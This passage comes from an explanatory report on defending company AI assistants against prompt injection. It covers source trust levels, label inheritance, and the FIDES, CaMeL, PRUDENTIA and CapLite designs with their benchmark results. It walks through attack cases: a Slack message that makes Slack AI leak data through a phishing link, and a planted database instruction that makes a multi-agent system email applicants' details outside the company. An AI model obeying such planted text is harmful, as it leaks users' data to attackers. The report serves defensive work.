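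The company has time to review only some sources. If staff save 400 outside files a year and each takes five minutes to review, review takes about 33 hours. At the same pace, 50,000 tickets would take about 4,200 hours, more than two full-time jobs. The company can review the files, but it has to admit the tickets unreviewed and keep them at level 1.

Approval should apply to the exact text the reviewer read. If a page's hash changes after approval, the page goes back into quarantine, and the assistant keeps using the approved version in the meantime. Schneider recommends keeping a tamper-proof log of every change and checking that updates come from authorised sources. Checking the source does little against a stolen account, and requiring a second person's approval helps more.

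### Separate indexes and inherited labels

Once the company has assigned levels, it can keep a separate index for each one. A question about parental leave then goes only to the index of reviewed policies, so tickets can't appear in the results, however closely they match. The company can instead keep a single index, which costs less to run, and record a level on every passage and filter every search by level. Schneider notes that many vector databases rely on the application to enforce these filters. If the application omits the filter from a search, that search exposes the whole index.

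A system that filters documents by who may read them still needs levels based on who wrote them. In August 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages. An attacker, who needed an account in the workspace, could post instructions in a public channel. When Slack AI retrieved that message to answer a colleague's question, it could build a phishing link that leaked data from the colleague's conversation. A read filter would have let the message through because the colleague was allowed to read public channels. According to Schneider, Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

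Levels also have to survive processing. When software splits a document, each passage takes the document's level. When a model writes a summary or a memory from several texts, the result takes the lowest level among them:

L(summary) = min(L(d₁), L(d₂), …, L(dₙ))

This rule addresses the loss of origin in the "Descaling guidance" page. The distributor's PDF is at level 1, so a summary that draws on it is at level 1, even if everything else in the folder came from staff. The rule also applies to memories. An assistant that has read a web page can only save notes at level 1, and the assistant drops to level 1 again when it retrieves one of those notes, even a month later.

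A label can carry a list of everyone who could have written a text, not just a number, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Combining two texts combines their lists, so the descaling summary would carry the label {distributor, colleague}, and a reviewer could see from it whom to doubt.

Giving an answer the lowest level among its inputs is often too pessimistic. If a model reads twenty documents and uses one, the answer still takes the lowest level of the twenty, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped it. Costa and colleagues point to research on methods that try to identify the inputs that mattered and then regenerate the answer from those alone, which can justify a higher level.

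Inheritance also stops when a person rewrites the content by hand. If the colleague reads the PDF and types her own page, the software treats the page as a new text by an employee and assigns it level 2.

### Limits on sending, writing and paying

The last set of controls applies once low-trust text is in the model's context. Costa and colleagues reduce them to two policies. Under the first, an assistant may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Under the second, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't prevent injection.

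Two 2025 designs, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, enforce such policies in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to follow them. Both develop Simon Willison's 2023 idea of having one model plan and use tools while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

### FIDES

Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant to summarise today's tickets about leaks and send the summary to the service manager. FIDES handles the request in five steps:

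1. The tool that fetches the tickets labels their text as untrusted.
2. The conversation so far is trusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model passes the variable to the quarantined model for a summary. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planning model requests a message to the service manager, with the second variable as the content.
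5. Ordinary code checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the employee's request, so the message goes out.

A planted instruction to email a stranger reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. The ticket text stays out of the planning model's context, so the low-water mark rule doesn't lower the assistant's integrity level.

Some tasks need the planning model to use a ticket's contents. It can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the check blocks consequential actions from that point. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's reply to yes or no. A policy may accept such a reply in a trusted decision because one bit can't carry an instruction, although the answer can still be wrong.

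Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions. They measured task completion without any attack. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
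| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stop the attacks, and hiding text in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the basic agent with the same checks completed 42%, which is the paper's headline gain of 8%. The unprotected agent completed 84%, so security lowered FIDES's completion rate by about 34 points with GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

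Many of the failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

The counts of zero successful attacks depend on a judgement about what qualifies as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the apparent successes against all their agents and excluded those that AgentDojo had misjudged, that the policy allowed, or that changed only text.

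### CaMeL

In CaMeL, as described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the planning model finishes its work before the system fetches any tickets. It writes a short Python program from the employee's request and the tools' documentation. The program fetches the tickets, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to the service manager. An interpreter runs the program, records which values each new value came from, and checks the operator's policies whenever the program calls a tool.

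The program may contain branches, such as sending an alert only if a ticket mentions fire, so a hostile ticket can influence which branch runs. But it can't add a step that isn't in the program. CaMeL is stricter here than FIDES, which can open a variable and change its plan, though the conversation then becomes untrusted.

Writing a complete program in advance is hard for small models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL and three other defences on AgentDojo's tasks with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. They also tested their own design, CapLite.

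| Defence | What sets the limits | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A privilege policy written by the model | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls written by the model | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A list of expected calls and values written by the model | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
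| CaMeL | A program written by the model, plus fixed policies | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Rules that code derives from the tools' descriptions | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL let through about one attack in 700, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks were on a single small model. It also completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of its runs ended without a working program, and on one of them 68% did.

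The table also shows the danger of letting a model write its own permissions. Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT all enforce their rules in code, but if the model writes a flawed rule, the code enforces that too. Larger models didn't solve this. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest.

CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five commercial models and by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The comparison with the small models is loose because the benchmarks differ, but a smaller loss for stronger models is plausible because CaMeL depends on good programming.

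### The designs of 2026

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose labels when one agent passes data to another. In their example, which uses three agents all running CaMeL, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator pasted the resulting summary into its request. The summary's origin was again lost, this time within a single task, and the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words. It therefore also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

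Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of data values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The unprotected rate varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the target have succeeded against every frontier model tested. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

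*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES designed to need fewer human approvals. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It can also request a person's endorsement of a text, which raises the text's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

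With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks. But an employee who endorses an email without spotting its hidden line gives the attacker the employee's authority. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, but they warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading. They leave the design of better prompts to future work.

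In CapLite, the last row of the table above, a planner that sees only the user's request lists the messages, payments and edits to make before the assistant reads anything else. No later step can add to the list. Code then checks that every recipient, amount and destination appears word for word in the request, and asks the user to confirm any that doesn't. "Refund €40 to the account in this ticket" would trigger a question because the account number is only in the ticket. The test counted every such question as a failure, so CapLite's 28.1% result somewhat understates what it could do with a person present. Most of its failures had other causes, mainly poor planning by small models.

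### False claims and wrong labels

None of these designs stops a false claim from corrupting an answer. If someone writes in a ticket that the manufacturer now recommends descaling every twelve months, the quarantined model can include that in its summary, and the service manager will read it without any tool call having broken a policy. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could even make the summary empty. They suggest requiring trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but an assistant under that policy couldn't send anyone a summary of their tickets.

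The benchmarks mostly don't score this damage. One attack in AgentDojo only tries to get a sentence into the final answer. Xu, Liu and Nakayama excluded it from their count of attacks because it involves no action, and they say that CapLite doesn't defend against it.

These controls work better when a false claim leads to an action. In the earlier example of an invoice with the wrong account number, a policy that requires a trusted number would block the payment. The operator can also use labels to warn readers, by displaying "based partly on unreviewed text" beside an answer. Readers must still judge the answer themselves, but the warning gives them a reason to check it.

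A reply to the user can leak data, although FIDES, as tested, treats it as harmless. EchoLeak got data out when the employee's software loaded a web address in Copilot's answer. An operator should therefore treat loading an outside address as sending data. CapLite does this for its tools and blocks them from fetching an address that the user didn't name.

Wrong labels are the more serious gap. If the company's software wrongly marks the "Descaling guidance" page as reviewed, FIDES will correctly enforce that label by showing the full text to the planning model and allowing any action that follows. The FIDES test couldn't reveal this problem, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That was a reasonable way to isolate the mechanism, but an operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use. The zeros in these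 tables therefore show results only for admission without errors.

### Official guidance

OWASP's 2025 top ten for language-model applications includes an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses. Schneider cites it for the risk that poor access controls expose sensitive embeddings, and for attacks that reconstruct 50% to 70% of a text's words from its vectors. Both risks come from people who read the corpus. To limit the risk from people who write to it, Schneider himself advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. This rule sorts sources into just two groups and leaves the operator to decide where a partner feed or an open wiki belongs.

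The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An operator can use it to list what might go wrong, but has to write a separate scale for rating the injection risk of documents.

### An illustrative policy

The table below is an untested illustration of how the coffee company might set its rules for the staff assistant. Internal documentation has two rows because a reviewed policy and an open wiki need different treatment. At level 1 the assistant may only answer questions and write drafts, and at level 2 it may also message colleagues. Anything more at these two levels needs the employee's approval. At level 3 the assistant may do whatever the employee may do.

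| Source | Level | Before the assistant can search it | Storage | What answers may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation, reviewed | 3 | A second person approves the exact text | Policy index | Company rules and settled facts |
| Internal documentation, unreviewed | 2, or the level of any lower text it draws on | The software records the editor and any outside source | Staff index | Working information, with the page named |
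| Partner feeds | 2 | Software checks values and compares versions; a reviewer reads changed free text | Partner index | Facts that the partner is responsible for |
| Third-party APIs | 2 for checked numbers and codes, 1 for free text | Software checks format and range | None, or a copy that expires | Prices and stock at the time of the call |
| User uploads | 1 | Software scans for malware and hidden text | The uploader's private index | Questions about the file itself |
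| Customer submissions | 1 | A spam filter and a scan for planted instructions | Ticket index | What customers report, not facts about machines |
| Web search results | 1 | Software removes hidden page elements | None | Questions that no other source answers, with the site named |

The column on answers is separate from the level, so the manufacturer's feed can be the best evidence on descaling intervals even though it cannot trigger a payment.

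Under these rules, the distributor's emailed PDF enters at level 1, like a customer's submission. If the colleague has the assistant summarise it, the summary is also at level 1, and the company can keep it out of the support assistant's index until somebody has phoned the manufacturer. If she types the page herself and doesn't mention the PDF, the page enters at level 2, and her colleagues may start telling customers to descale every month.
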